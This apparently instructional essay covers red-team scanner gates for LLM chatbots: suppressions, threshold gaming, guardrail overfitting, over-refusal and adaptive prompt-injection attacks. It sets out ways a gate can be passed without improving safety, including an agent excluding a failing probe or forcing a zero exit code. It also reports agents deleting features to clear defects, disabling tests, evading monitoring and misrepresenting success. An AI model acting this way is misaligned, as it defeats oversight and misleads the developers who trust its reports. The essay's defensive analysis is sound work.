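In one case, a comment at the top of a test file silenced three warnings about code that accessed another object's private attribute. It later hid 56 more, all about a different private attribute and all at least 264 lines further down. The developers might well have approved all 56, because tests often use private attributes. Hu and colleagues call such suppressions "potentially unintended", which is appropriate because nobody asked the developers whether they wanted to see the extra warnings.

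In another case, closer to what happens with a scanner, a developer had suppressed a warning that a method's arguments didn't match those in its base class. The suppression was already useless when somebody switched to a different base class. The method hadn't changed, but it now triggered a new warning, which the old comment hid.

These results are mainly about code tidiness. Only 39 of the 7,357 Python suppressions (0.5%) concerned security, while 35.5% concerned conventions such as naming. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a forgotten suppression hides something dangerous. The low security figure also doesn't show that developers are careful with security warnings, because we don't know how many such warnings Pylint raised.

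### Do developers mostly suppress false positives?

Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. Of these, 168 had suppressions in a filter file (a configuration file) and 91 had them in the code. The researchers read a sample of each and judged that false positives explained only 5% of the suppressions in filter files and 4% of those in code. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that false positives were the most common reason, at 34%.

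Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define false positives. In their Java study, Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate class, "wrong tool assumption", for cases where the tool correctly recognised a pattern but the pattern didn't matter there, or where the suggested fix wasn't worth the effort. That class covered 40% of the filter-file sample and 34% of the in-code sample. Hu and colleagues counted some similar cases as false positives. For instance, the analysis tool PMD misjudged tests written for an Android framework because it treated them as ordinary Java tests. In the Java study, "wrong tool assumption" and false positives together cover 45% and 38% of suppressions, slightly more than Hu's figure. This overstates the match a little, because some of the fixes that weren't worth the effort would have gone into another of Hu's classes.

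The two studies also used different data. Hu's reasons come from 33 Python commits and from student projects in Java and JavaScript, and the students had to justify every warning they left unfixed. A fault in one tool's JavaScript parser caused 51 of the 158 false positives. Without those, the share of false positives falls to about 26%. Liargkovas and colleagues counted each kind of warning in a broad exclusion separately, so an exclusion for machine-generated files could count many times without involving any false positives. The tools may also differ in accuracy, but neither study tested them on the same code.

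Liargkovas and colleagues classed 27% of filter-file suppressions and 34% of in-code suppressions as technical debt, meaning the warning was correct but the developers had put off the work. This result is more worrying for a scanner gate, where the equivalent is a successful attack that the team believes is real but tells the scanner to ignore.

### How teams can suppress scanner findings

Scanners have close equivalents of all these forms, though most of them are wide.

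| In static analysis | On a scanner | What it can hide later |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on one line | One finding accepted, or one result changed to a pass | A worse reply to the same attack |
| Rule switched off | One probe skipped | Any success with that kind of attack |
| Group of rules switched off | A whole category skipped | Any success in the category, including with probes added later |
| Looser setting for a rule, such as allowed complexity | Higher limit for one category | Any rise that stays under the new limit |
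| Baseline of old warnings | List of attacks already known to work | A worse reply to a listed attack |

Promptfoo's paid version has the narrowest controls. According to Promptfoo's *Findings and Reports*, a user can mark a finding as fixed, ignored or a false positive, change its severity, or change a single test result from a failure to a pass. A team can exclude more by leaving out plugins, the modules that generate attacks. Promptfoo has 157 plugins in six categories, according to its *Red Team Plugins*.

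garak's controls work on groups of attacks. In the syntax that garak's *run.spec selection grammar* sets out, a minus sign in front of a probe, a family of probes, a tag or an "intent" (the kind of harm an attack aims at) excludes it. The setting `probes.dan,-probes.dan.DanInTheWild` runs a family of jailbreaks except for one probe. Excluding an intent also removes everything filed beneath it, as garak's *Getting Started* explains. Some probes are inactive by default, so they don't run even if nobody excludes them.

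A team can also exclude an attack by listing only the ones it wants to run. Red Hat tells customers who want to skip the translation attacks in its packaged risk assessment to supply a list of the five remaining probes. At first, this has the same effect as excluding the translation attacks by name. But if a new version adds a probe, a team with a fixed list will skip that one too.

Some settings suppress findings without targeting a specific attack. For example, raising garak's cut-off for a hit from 0.5 to 0.9 removes all findings that scored between those values, across all probes. Replacing a probe's evaluator can have a similar effect, and NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* advises users to do this only when they have a reason to override the recommended evaluator.

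Baselines work less well on a scanner because its results vary between runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of attempts and the scanner makes five attempts per prompt. The chance that all five fail when the team creates the baseline is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, and the chance that at least one succeeds in the next scan is about 67%. The chance that both happen, so that the next scan reports the attack as new, is about 22%. With 100 such prompts, the team would get about 22 "new" findings from an unchanged product. More attempts per prompt would help, but a team may find it easier to exclude the category.

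### An excluded category and a new model

The shop with the support chatbot might run 100 requests for malware in every scan, and the chatbot writes malware in 1% of attempts. The scan judges the replies with the illustrative text matcher, which flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, so it reports about 31 successes. A developer spends five hours reading them to find one real success. The team then excludes the category and writes an accurate comment, "noisy evaluator", next to the setting.

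Eight months later, the team replaces the model with a cheaper one that writes malware in 30% of attempts. The release passes because the gate runs only the other 24 categories, and their results look normal. The evaluator is still just as noisy, so the reason for excluding the malware category still holds. But the team never recorded that the exclusion was harmless only because the old model nearly always refused to write malware.

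The noisy evaluator would have caught the change. With the new model, the reported attack success rate (ASR) would have risen from about 31% to 48%:

$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.48$$

If the team had raised the category's limit to 40% instead of excluding it, the old model would have failed the gate only about 2% of the time and the new one about 93%. Raising the limit is therefore much safer than excluding the category when an evaluator is noisy but still flags real successes more often than failed attacks. Raising the limit wouldn't work for garak's Misleading category, where the evaluator was nearly always wrong.

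The team could also have tried to reduce the evaluator's errors. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes most wrong verdicts by its model-based grader to missing information about the application and recommends describing the application in more detail. This takes longer than switching off a plugin, but the scanner keeps testing that category.

### Why scanner exclusions age badly

Developers can suppress a static analysis warning with a comment on the line of code that triggers it. Anyone who later edits the line sees the comment, and deleting the line removes both. A red-team scanner's exclusions, however, usually sit in a settings file that developers have no reason to open when they change the chatbot.

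The exclusion can remain in place after a change to the model, system prompt, tools, guardrails or evaluator means it is no longer justified. The Python method with the new base class shows the same problem in static analysis, but that change was in the project's own history, whereas a provider can replace a model without the team knowing.

The contents of an excluded category can also change. If a team excludes an intent in garak because its three probes are useless, and the developers later add a useful fourth, the exclusion covers that one too. Excluding individual prompts avoids this, but it doesn't work well when a model writes new attacks for each scan, because a slightly reworded attack would come back as a new finding and the team would have to exclude it again.

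The biggest difference between a suppressed warning and a skipped probe is that the skipped probe produces no results. Pylint finds a suppressed warning and then hides it, so Hu and colleagues could count useless suppressions and newly hidden warnings. If garak never sends an attack, nobody can tell from its log whether the attack would now succeed. Accepted findings in a tool like promptfoo are less of a problem if the attack still runs and someone can look up the result.

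When a user excludes a finding in AuditAgent, a code-auditing tool, it automatically filters similar findings out of all future scans of that repository. According to Nethermind, which documents the tool, some may reappear if code changes could make them relevant again. A red-team scanner could likewise restore suppressed findings when the team changes the system prompt or chooses a new model. This would be harder when the provider changes the model without notice.

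Scanner exclusions therefore probably hide serious problems more often than Pylint comments do, although nobody seems to have counted. A team could check by running its excluded probes once and reading a sample of the successful attacks. Even a scan of all 25 categories costs about $20 at the price Erez and colleagues report. If year-old exclusions still hide only false findings, exclusions stay accurate for longer than argued here.

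### When an AI agent decides

Developers can now let AI agents decide whether to fix or suppress a warning. CodeCureAgent, which Joos and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, handles one SonarQube warning at a time. A first agent reads the code and the rule's documentation, then assesses whether the warning is correct, whether the developer may have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. A second agent fixes the warnings that the first one considers real and suppresses the others.

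The agent classified 696 of 1,000 warnings as real and 304 as false positives. The researchers checked 291 of these verdicts, one for each rule in the sample. The agent was right about 186 of the 191 warnings it had called real and 81 of the 100 it had called false positives, so it had marked 19 real warnings for suppression. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which was a small model even in 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

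The system's automatic checks are unlikely to catch this mistake. They accept a change if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear and the tests pass. A wrong suppression meets all four conditions because it hides the warning without changing the program's behaviour. The checks approved 303 of the 304 suppressions. Joos and colleagues limited the damage by telling the agent to prefer comments that cover a single line, since wider suppressions can hide future warnings.

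*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents Evident, a system in which a language model writes a small test program around the suspicious code and a conventional analyser then determines whether the reported error can occur. The researchers tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When they let the model make the final decision instead, the system started to dismiss real bugs.

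*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models tend to act on false positives that developers ignore, and so change code that was fine. Telling a model to ignore certain alerts wasn't enough, so the paper recommends filtering them out before they reach the model. With such models, suppression also protects working code from unnecessary repairs.

An agent can also get rid of a problem by deleting the feature that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 rule violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and had Claude models repair them. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, deleted the new feature in 44 of 125 runs when it had no external checker. It never did so when it received the checker's findings and a warning whenever a new file disappeared. With the findings but not the warning, it deleted the feature in 17 runs.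 Wynter's company sells the checker, but a separate program scored the runs.

This experiment can't show how often agents would suppress a rule instead, because the agents couldn't edit the projects' rule files. At least one small open-source tool, thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, flags suppressions that AI agents add without a justification approved by a human. If a team keeps its scanner settings in the same repository as its chatbot, an agent with permission to edit them could clear a failing category by adding a minus sign and the name of a probe. The project would still build and pass its ordinary tests.

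## How a system can pass the gate without becoming safer

An agent that excludes a failing probe gets the build through the gate without making the chatbot any safer. People can exclude probes too, and they have several other ways to get the same result.

Threshold gaming means changing the gate, the test or the product so that a build passes, knowing that this doesn't reduce the risk the gate is meant to limit. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* describes this as the weak version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if managers judge a team by its number of open bugs, people will close bug reports for no good reason.

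An honest adjustment can look the same in the settings file as one made only to pass the gate. For example, a team whose malware evaluator wrongly flags 30% of failed attacks has a good reason to raise that category's limit to 40%. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the team would have made the same change if the build had passed.

Unintended overfitting happens when a team improves its chatbot against the scanner's attacks and believes the chatbot is now safer, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other attacks. Restricting who can change the gate may prevent gaming, but it doesn't reduce overfitting.

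### Ways to lower the score

| Change | Effect on the gate | Effect on the product | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit moved just above the current score | Same score now passes | None | A record of every limit next to the score that preceded it |
| Easier probes | Score falls | None | The new probes, run on the previous release |
| Fewer attempts | Bad builds pass by luck more often | None | A confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) |
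| More lenient evaluator | Score falls | None | The saved replies, scored again by the old evaluator and by a person |
| Bad category averaged with good ones | Overall score looks low | None | The ASR of the worst category |
| Guardrail tuned to public attack texts | Score falls | Blocks known wordings, and perhaps little else | Attacks that nobody used for tuning |
| More refusals | Score falls | Harder to attack, but less useful | The share of ordinary requests that the system completes |

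The simplest way to pass the gate without making the system safer is to raise the limit. If a release scores 6% against a limit of 5%, the team can raise the limit to 7%. One such change may be reasonable, but if the team does this after every failure, the limit just rises with the score.

Changing the probes is harder to notice. Suppose half of a 100-attempt scan uses Crescendo, which succeeds 20% of the time, and the other half uses old jailbreaks that never work. The ASR is 10%. With 10 Crescendo attempts and 90 old jailbreaks, it falls to 2%. The previous release would also score 2% on the new mix, so running the new scan on that release would show that the product hadn't improved.

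Cutting the number of attempts doesn't change the expected ASR, but it makes a product more likely to pass a gate that fails on any successful attack. A product with a true ASR of 8% would pass about 19% of the time with 20 attempts, but almost never with 100. A confidence interval would make the weakness of the 20-attempt pass obvious, because zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true ASR as high as 14%, compared with 3% for 100 attempts.

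A team can also pick whichever evaluator gives the lowest score, and Erez and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter.

### An average that hides an exposed category

Suppose the shop with the support chatbot scans 25 categories with 100 attacks each, and its gate blocks any release with an average ASR above 5%. In 24 categories, 2% of attacks succeed. In the remaining one, where a hidden instruction in an email asks for a refund to a stranger's card, 70% succeed. The average is

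$$\frac{24 \times 2\% + 70\%}{25} = 4.72\%$$

and the release passes. An attacker has no reason to spread attempts evenly over 25 categories, though. Someone who sends ten of these emails can expect about seven refunds.

The average can even hide a category that gets worse. If the team brings the other 24 categories down to 1% while the refund attack starts to work every time, the average is 4.96% and the release still passes.

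This can happen unintentionally, since an average is an obvious way to summarise 25 numbers. It becomes gaming if the team switches to an average because it knows about the refund category. The simplest remedy is a second limit on the worst category, set much higher than the overall limit to avoid the false failures that come with 25 separate tests. A limit of 20% would catch the refund attack, and a category with a true ASR of 2% would almost never exceed it by chance.

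### What software projects show about gaming

The closest parallel in ordinary software is test coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Many teams fail a build if coverage is too low. *Test Coverage* (2013) points out that a developer can raise coverage by writing tests that call a few methods and never check the results. This is expert opinion and doesn't measure how often developers do it.

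Zampetti et al. (2020) compiled 79 bad practices in continuous integration from interviews with 13 practitioners and from 533 Stack Overflow posts. One is to set the coverage limit at whatever earlier builds reached. Of the 23 other developers who answered a question about this practice, 30% agreed that it was bad and 35% disagreed. Both views make sense, depending on how the limit moves. A coverage limit that starts at the current level and only rises will stop coverage from getting worse, and a scanner limit that only falls would work the same way. But a limit that moves in either direction to match the latest build won't prevent results from getting worse.

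The catalogue also includes skipping pipeline steps just to make a failing build pass, which is much closer to gaming. Surprisingly, the 24 developers who rated it split evenly, with 46% on each side. Gaming seems especially likely in the setting one interviewee described: "Our client dictates the quality gates. We have only to meet these gates".

*Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (Nocera, Fucci and Scanniello, 2025) examined the gates of 265 open-source projects that use SonarQube's online service. About 45% had replaced the built-in gate with their own conditions. The published counts imply that half of these 120 custom gates left out the built-in condition on test coverage for new code, while only a fifth left out the one on security. This might mean that teams drop the conditions they find hardest to meet. But some teams may measure coverage another way, and the study doesn't report whether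 the custom gates were stricter or looser overall.

A team can also keep a check but tell the pipeline to ignore its failures. Vassallo, Proksch and colleagues, in *Configuration Smells in Continuous Delivery Pipelines*, found this in 5.4% of 5,312 projects on GitLab, a code-hosting platform, and in 17% of those with long configuration files. They excluded security-testing jobs because GitLab's own templates ignore those jobs' failures by default. Many security checks therefore start out unable to block anything, even though no one on the team chose that.

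None of these studies found a developer loosening a gate while knowing that the product was no better, and I found no study that looked for this with red-team scanners. I infer that teams game scanner gates because they have an incentive to and the settings are easy to change.

Researchers could use version control records to test whether teams game the gate by changing its limits. If gaming is common, most changes should come soon after a failed scan and loosen the limit, often to just above the failing score. Teams that adjust their limits for good reasons should also change them after passes, and sometimes tighten them.

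### Guardrails on public and unseen attacks

The evidence for overfitting is better. garak's attacks are public, and the tool logs each one that succeeds, so a developer can tune a guardrail to the exact texts the next scan will send.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0% of them correctly, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly.

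Part of the gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, and a guardrail should let harmless prompts through. A guardrail that blocks almost nothing will therefore do much better on the public set. The table separates out the harmful prompts, using Young's totals. It gives ranges because Young doesn't report results for the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

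| Guardrail | Gap in overall accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 26 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, but LlamaGuard's gap seems to come entirely from the mix of prompts, because LlamaGuard was about equally bad at catching harmful ones in both sets.

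Even Qwen3Guard's drop doesn't prove that it had trained on the public prompts, as Young acknowledges. The new prompts also differed in style, often presenting a request as business or research, and some were ambiguous. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guardrail that sees only this message has little reason to block it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a more controlled test, using classifiers that detect attacks from a language model's internal activity. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In the usual test, a classifier trains on part of each dataset and is scored on the rest. Fomin also trained the classifiers on 17 datasets, scored them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

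The measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models in the main comparison, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The likely explanation is that the classifier partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was usually enough to get the answer right. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. One of the harmless datasets consisted of emails from the energy company Enron, so a classifier might learn to treat anything formatted like an email as safe. Such a classifier could miss attacks on the shop,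 whose attackers send emails.

Public attacks may also be easy to recognise by their vocabulary. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known collections, contain an unusual number of openly incriminating phrases, such as "commit identity theft". In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a classifier that used only individual words was competitive with other guardrails on data similar to its training set.

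The most dramatic result comes from *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that a detector from the company Protect AI had a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on an unseen one. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the detector is designed to detect injected instructions and the unseen set contains plain harmful requests. The detector may have scored zero because such requests are outside its task.

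None of these tests of guardrails and classifiers involved anyone trying to get a release past a gate. But they show that a large improvement on public attacks can be mostly limited to those attacks. A team that tunes a guardrail to its scanner's log should expect the same problem, probably a worse one, because it has far fewer examples than these developers had.

### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%. Unlike loosening the limit, adding refusals does make a system harder to attack, so the low score is correct, but the gate doesn't measure how much usefulness the system loses.

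If the shop adds a strict email filter that cuts the refund attack's success rate from 12% to 2% but also blocks some honest customers' emails, the gate records a clear improvement, and no scan counts the blocked emails.

Guardrails differ widely in how they balance blocking harmful prompts against allowing harmless ones. In Young's error analysis, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 25.7% of harmless ones. A community version of LlamaGuard let through 88.1% of harmful prompts and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. A gate that measures only attacks would strongly favour the IBM model, even though many businesses couldn't use a filter that blocks a quarter of harmless prompts.

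*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* describes a similar trade-off. Guardrails in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo made the model Vicuna-13b better at detecting and refusing attacks, but they also raised its false-positive rate. SmoothLLM, another defence, performed poorly on harmless prompts, a weakness its original evaluation hadn't revealed.

Extra refusals aren't necessarily gaming. A bank might reasonably decide that its chatbot should never discuss transfers, and accept the complaints. Before it decides, the team should run ordinary requests alongside the attacks and measure how many the chatbot completes. Public test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal, but a sample of the shop's own customer emails would be better. The chatbot is most likely to wrongly refuse requests that resemble attacks, which for this shop are honest requests for refunds.

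### Coding agents that delete the feature

In Wynter's experiment, coding agents sometimes cleared a defect by deleting the new feature. The experiment was mainly a test of CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's own company develops.

The 25 pull requests came from ten open-source projects, and each added a small feature. Together they contained 31 planted defects, such as console output where the project forbids it, or a new command without its required test. Three Claude models of different sizes each worked on every pull request five times in each of three setups, for 125 runs per model and setup.

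In the first setup, the agent reviewed the change alone and fixed whatever problems it found. In the second, it received CodeAssure's findings. In the third, it received the findings plus a warning if a file added by the pull request disappeared. The table gives the number of runs that removed the feature and then the share that produced a proper repair, meaning one that compiled and kept the feature.

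| Model | Alone | Findings, no deletion check | Findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 removed, 26% repaired | 19 removed, 54% repaired | 7 removed, 69% repaired |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 removed, 46% repaired | 29 removed, 70% repaired | 2 removed, 90% repaired |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 removed, 45% repaired | 17 removed, 85% repaired | 0 removed, 93% repaired |

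A score that counted only whether the defect was gone would have given Fable 80% when it worked alone, almost twice its real repair rate. It would also have ranked Fable above Sonnet, which scored 72% by that measure but repaired slightly more runs.

The middle column is closest to an ordinary gate, because the agent has a list of findings to clear and no warning against deletion. Comparing it with the last column is the fairest test of the deletion check, because only the check differed, whereas agents working alone had no findings and different instructions. Without the check, the share of proper repairs was 15 percentage points lower for Haiku, 21 for Sonnet and 8 for Fable, though Fable's drop could be due to chance.

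The deletion check also missed some deletions because it looks only for missing or emptied files. In 21 runs across all the setups, agents working on two Python pull requests kept the new file but deleted the validator inside it, which checks incoming data and was the reason for the pull request.

The results don't show that the agents were trying to cheat. They were told to fix any problems the change introduced, and deleting the change literally does that. Fable working alone also deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests with no defect, so some deletions weren't responses to a real problem.

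Wynter has a commercial interest in both main results, that agents delete features and that the checker stops them. The program that scored the runs was separate from the checker, but the same team wrote both. Wynter published the outcome of every run, so others can check the statistics but can't rescore the code. A replication by a team with no commercial interest in the results would be valuable.

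Over-refusal is the same kind of failure, because it also removes violations by removing something useful, and a measure that counts only violations treats this as a success. A deleted file is easier to catch because a reviewer can see it in the proposed change, while a wrongly refused customer may simply leave. Wynter's deletion check suggests that measuring the loss directly can help a lot, so a limit on refused ordinary requests might do the same for a chatbot. As with the validators, though, a chatbot could meet that limit and still be useless by giving vague answers instead of refusing.

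A larger model won't necessarily avoid the problem. Working alone, Fable removed the feature more than three times as often as Haiku.

### Who may change the gate's settings

Wynter's agents could read the projects' rule files but not edit them. Many teams give their agents write access to the whole repository, which may include the scanner's limits, its list of probes, the number of attempts and the evaluator's instructions.

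We don't know how often agents use such access to loosen a scanner gate, but they sometimes do similar things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. Some sessions may have involved both. Agents merged changes without authorisation, falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, and disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't do so. At those rates, a team running 100 sessions a week would see about two cases of each kind every week.

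The agent that writes the product therefore shouldn't be able to change the gate by itself. It can still propose a change, because agents will sometimes be right that an evaluator is broken. The proposal should be separate from any change to the product, since a new limit is one line and easy to miss among several hundred others. Approval should come from someone who isn't waiting for the release.

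The restriction also has to cover the pipeline file and any script that runs the scanner. Otherwise an agent could leave the limit at 5% and make the script return exit code 0 whatever the score.

Requiring approval can delay urgent fixes. If an evaluator breaks on a Friday afternoon and blocks every release, the team will want to fix it immediately, but the one person who can approve the fix may have gone home. Teams that run into this a few times will probably let more people approve fixes, or start approving them without reading them.

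Restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent overfitting or over-refusal. The agent must be able to edit the system prompt and the guardrail to fix real findings. It usually needs to read the successful attacks too, and it can then write a filter that blocks those exact sentences. A team can catch both problems only by testing with attacks the agent hasn't seen and with ordinary requests.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) encourages organisations that evaluate AI systems to analyse agent transcripts and look for cheating. An agent's written reasoning may reveal that it loosened a check on purpose. But developers should be careful about penalising what they find there during training, because a model can learn to stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it.

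## What a passed scan does and does not show

When a team configures its scan honestly, uses a good evaluator and has a chatbot that still helps ordinary customers, a pass shows that the score stayed under the limit for the probes, number of attempts and evaluator used. How much it also shows about the product's safety depends on the scan's size and how closely its attacks resemble the ones the product will face.

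### How much a clean scan rules out

Suppose that a category produces no successes in $n$ independent attempts. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of getting through at least once.

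| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that 100 tries at that rate succeed at least once | Chance that the scan misses an attack that works 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 44% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The top row shows 95% because, at the highest plausible rate, an attacker who makes as many tries as the scanner did succeeds 95% of the time, whatever the size of the scan.

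Most gates also allow a few successes, which raises the upper bound on the true success rate. The 100-attempt gate from the earlier examples passes a build with five successes, a result compatible with a true rate of about 10%. The bound rises further when the evaluator misses successes. If it catches 70% of real successes, as PyRIT's goal check does, a bound of 1% becomes about 1.4%.

The attempts are rarely independent, either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction for prompts or replies that come in similar groups. If each group has $m$ members and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ attempts are worth roughly

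$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With garak's default of five replies per prompt, 300 attempts cover only 60 prompts. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 100 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3%. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, describes this substitution as a rough approximation. But it moves the bound in the right direction, and ignoring the grouping makes a scan look stronger than it is.

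A clean scan is still evidence. Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and measures a result by how much it should change the odds between two hypotheses. If a team is unsure whether its true rate is 1% or 0.5%, then 300 clean attempts favour the lower rate by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.995}{0.99}\right)^{300} \approx 4.5$$

The same scan result is only 1.16 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.05% as it is if the rate is 0.1%. A scan of ordinary size can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. That may be enough when the concern is a chatbot swearing at customers, but a 0.1% weakness may be the one that matters in a chatbot that can move money.

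These figures apply only to attacks drawn the same way as the scan's. Kaur points out that zero successes on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the success rate for another. An attack that always fails in the scan's format could always succeed in a format the scan doesn't include. Teams can't easily check how realistic their attacks are without a large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with, and Kaur knows of none.

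### What static analysis tools miss

Researchers can check how far to trust a clean static analysis report by running the tools on code with known vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six tools, five free and one commercial, on 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities in real programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them, and the 47% comes from the most generous way of counting a detection.

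Combining the tools reduced the share of vulnerabilities missed to between 30% and 69%, but also flagged about 15 percentage points more functions for someone to read. Earlier tests produced much better results because they used artificial bugs, which are usually small changes to a single instruction. Infer, one of the six tools, had found 79% of the vulnerabilities in a well-known artificial test set. A scanner's developers could get a similarly inflated result by testing it on a chatbot with obvious planted weaknesses.

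Scanners more closely resemble fuzzers, which feed automatically generated inputs to a running program and watch for crashes. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) ran 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on 112 known bugs in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*. Each fuzzer had ten runs of 48 hours, far longer than any build pipeline would allow. Fuzzers found 43 of the bugs and static analysers appeared to find 40, with only ten in common, so no tool found the other 39.

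The static analysis figure was too high because a bug counted as found whenever a tool reported a similar type of problem in the right function. Two researchers then read the reports for the affected functions and judged whether a reviewer could have identified the bug from them. By that standard, the static analysers had found 12 bugs, so at least 57 of the 112 went undetected.

Together, the 13 fuzzers found only six more bugs than the best one found alone. If scanners overlap in the same way, which seems likely when many of them replay the same public jailbreaks, a second scanner will add less than its list of probes suggests. A different method, such as having an experienced person try to get a refund, should add more.

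Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested whether static analysers can tell vulnerable code from repaired code. They used 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions from 1,116 open-source projects, and counted each tool's warnings in the files that the repair had changed. Across seven tool configurations, a random vulnerable version had more warnings than a random repaired one between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

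A count of warnings is a crude measure, because one correct warning can be lost among several irrelevant ones. But a gate that blocks on the number of warnings uses the same measure. In these tests, a team could have learned almost nothing from a low count about whether the code contained the vulnerability.

Some of the clean results came from analyses that had hardly run. Semgrep had parsing errors or timeouts in 79% of the cases, yet every run reported success, so a pipeline that checks only the exit code would have treated them all as complete. Scanner gates can have the same flaw. For example, promptfoo's sample script checks for failures but not for errors.

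### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Someone attacking a chatbot can read its refusal and try something else, so passing a fixed list of attacks may be weak evidence of how well the product will resist a person.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods they thought likely to beat it. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the target's responses and revises the most promising candidates. One version uses a language model to suggest the revisions, and another trains an attacker model by rewarding it for each success.

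The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, for example, is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. It uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a public test environment for models that use tools, the fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

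Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could beat a defence at all, not how many resources that would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests they gave the attack program information that an outsider wouldn't have, such as a filter's confidence score. Their figures therefore don't predict what will happen to a product.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker and cheaper attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model uses a ranked list of past attempts to identify the likely kind of defence and write a new attempt. After a few rounds, the attacker keeps the best one. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker had a 28% success rate. Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attack program the filter's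 scores, had reached 71% against PIGuard, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

Five of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero with GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacker made progress against all five except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent and found that a hand-made adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. That result comes from a single attack repeated in three runs, and the paper calls the contrast with other defences "suggestive, not conclusive".

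The result makes sense, though. A filter has to recognise an attack, and an attacker can keep rewording it, whereas a rule that allows refunds only to the original card doesn't depend on the wording.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
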